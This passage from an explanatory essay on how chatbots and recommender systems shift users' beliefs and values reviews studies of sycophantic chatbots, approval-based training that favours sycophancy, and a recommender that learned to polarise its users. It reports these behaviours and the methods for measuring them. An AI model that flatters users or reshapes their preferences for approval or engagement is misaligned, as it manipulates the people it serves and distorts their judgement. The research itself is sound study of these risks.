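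Participants were randomly assigned to groups, so an exogenous model can't explain the differences between the groups. The chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations, so they weren't adapting to their users. But the shift towards asking the chatbot for advice could be a change of belief. Participants may always have wanted to feel understood and learned that a chatbot could make them feel that way. Feeling understood by the chatbot statistically accounted for 59 per cent of the shift, and finding it helpful for 48 per cent (the two overlap).

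The lower satisfaction with social life looks more like a changed reward function, because participants saw people about as much as before and felt no less understood by them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding raised the standard by which participants judged their friends. But comparing these ratings raises the same problem as comparing the two Bobs' numbers. The difference of 0.19 points could mean that participants valued the same evening with friends less, or that they used the scale differently after experiencing something they would rate higher.

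The sycophancy in this study came from the researchers' instructions to the chatbot, not from training on approval. In a separate experiment with 500 people who tried all three styles, 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Training on approval would therefore tend to favour sycophancy, which changes people a little. But training could produce a sycophantic chatbot even if sycophancy never changed anyone, because many people already like being agreed with. To confirm the DR-MDP's distinctive prediction, researchers would need to show that the change in people raised their later approval and that training favoured sycophancy for this reason, which none of these studies with real people tested.

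Other experiments leave similar alternatives open. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people who had shared their emotions with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time, but they chose immediately afterwards, so the effect may have been temporary. To address this, the researchers designed a month-long study with OpenAI in which people had daily conversations and were randomly assigned to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to make the model seek or avoid a relationship with the user to different degrees, and tracked users' preferences over 20 daily sessions. If preferences change more when the adjustment is stronger, that is good evidence that the model causes the change, but it doesn't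 show whether users' beliefs or values have changed.

On recommendation platforms, a lasting change in behaviour may come from the recommender rather than from a change in the person. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a randomised field experiment in which a content moderation campaign unexpectedly made a platform more engaging, even after the campaign ended. The evidence suggested that this happened because the recommender had learned from what people did during the campaign and changed their feeds. A researcher who looked only at clicks could have concluded that the campaign had changed users' tastes.

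### What would have to be measured?

To test whether videos change viewers like Bob, researchers could randomly assign some viewers to see the videos and others to see none, then give everyone the same feed, which wouldn't adapt to them. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) shows that large platforms can run the first part of such a test. Netflix randomly showed more of certain kinds of title to eight groups of about a million users each for five weeks. People may watch a series during the extra recommendations only because they notice it, but prominence can't explain a difference that persists once everyone has the same feed.

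The researchers would next have to separate beliefs from values. They could ask both groups to rate the same videos, then show them reliable evidence against the videos' claims and ask again. If the influenced group's ratings returned to normal, the videos had probably changed only its beliefs. If the group accepted the evidence and still wanted the videos, its values had probably changed. The researchers should also have both groups rate unrelated items, to check whether the groups use the scale the same way.

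Estimating θ itself requires further assumptions. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories of recommendations and clicks. The network estimated a user's next preferences from their history, and a fixed formula converted this estimate into a prediction of the next click. The network learned how preferences change by comparing its predictions with actual clicks, without observing the preferences themselves. It did almost as well as a method that knew the true dynamics, and could predict how users' preferences would change under random recommendations, which were not in its training data.

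The learned model's estimates were less reliable for the recommender that influenced users most. That recommender's true score was −1.09, judged by the preferences users would have developed under random recommendations, but the model estimated 2.05. The model still ranked it below the penalised recommender, so engineers could have used the estimates to choose between the two, but they would have greatly underestimated the harm.

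The method also relies on its formula for how preferences lead to clicks. For two equally prominent videos, this is the Bradley–Terry model with each video's value multiplied by β, a measure of how consistently the person picks what they prefer. If the probability of picking the first video rises from 73 to 88 per cent, β times the difference in value doubles from 1 to 2. The difference in value may have doubled, or the person may be choosing twice as consistently. Both explanations predict the same clicks, so more data of this kind can't show which is right. The estimates stayed fairly accurate in a simulation with some errors in the formula, but there the researchers knew the true preferences and could check.

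Even a perfect formula would recover only part of a DR-MDP. Clicks come from whoever the person is at the time, so Carroll and colleagues point out that a system trained on them never learns how one self would rate what happens to another. A service could learn from clicks that natural Bob dislikes videos today and that influenced Bob likes them tomorrow. To learn what natural Bob thinks of tomorrow's videos, someone would have to ask him before he sees the first one.

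A system can influence people without any of this information. The recommender that learned to polarise its users had no estimate of their opinions. It observed only how many articles of each kind it had shown a user and how many the user had clicked.
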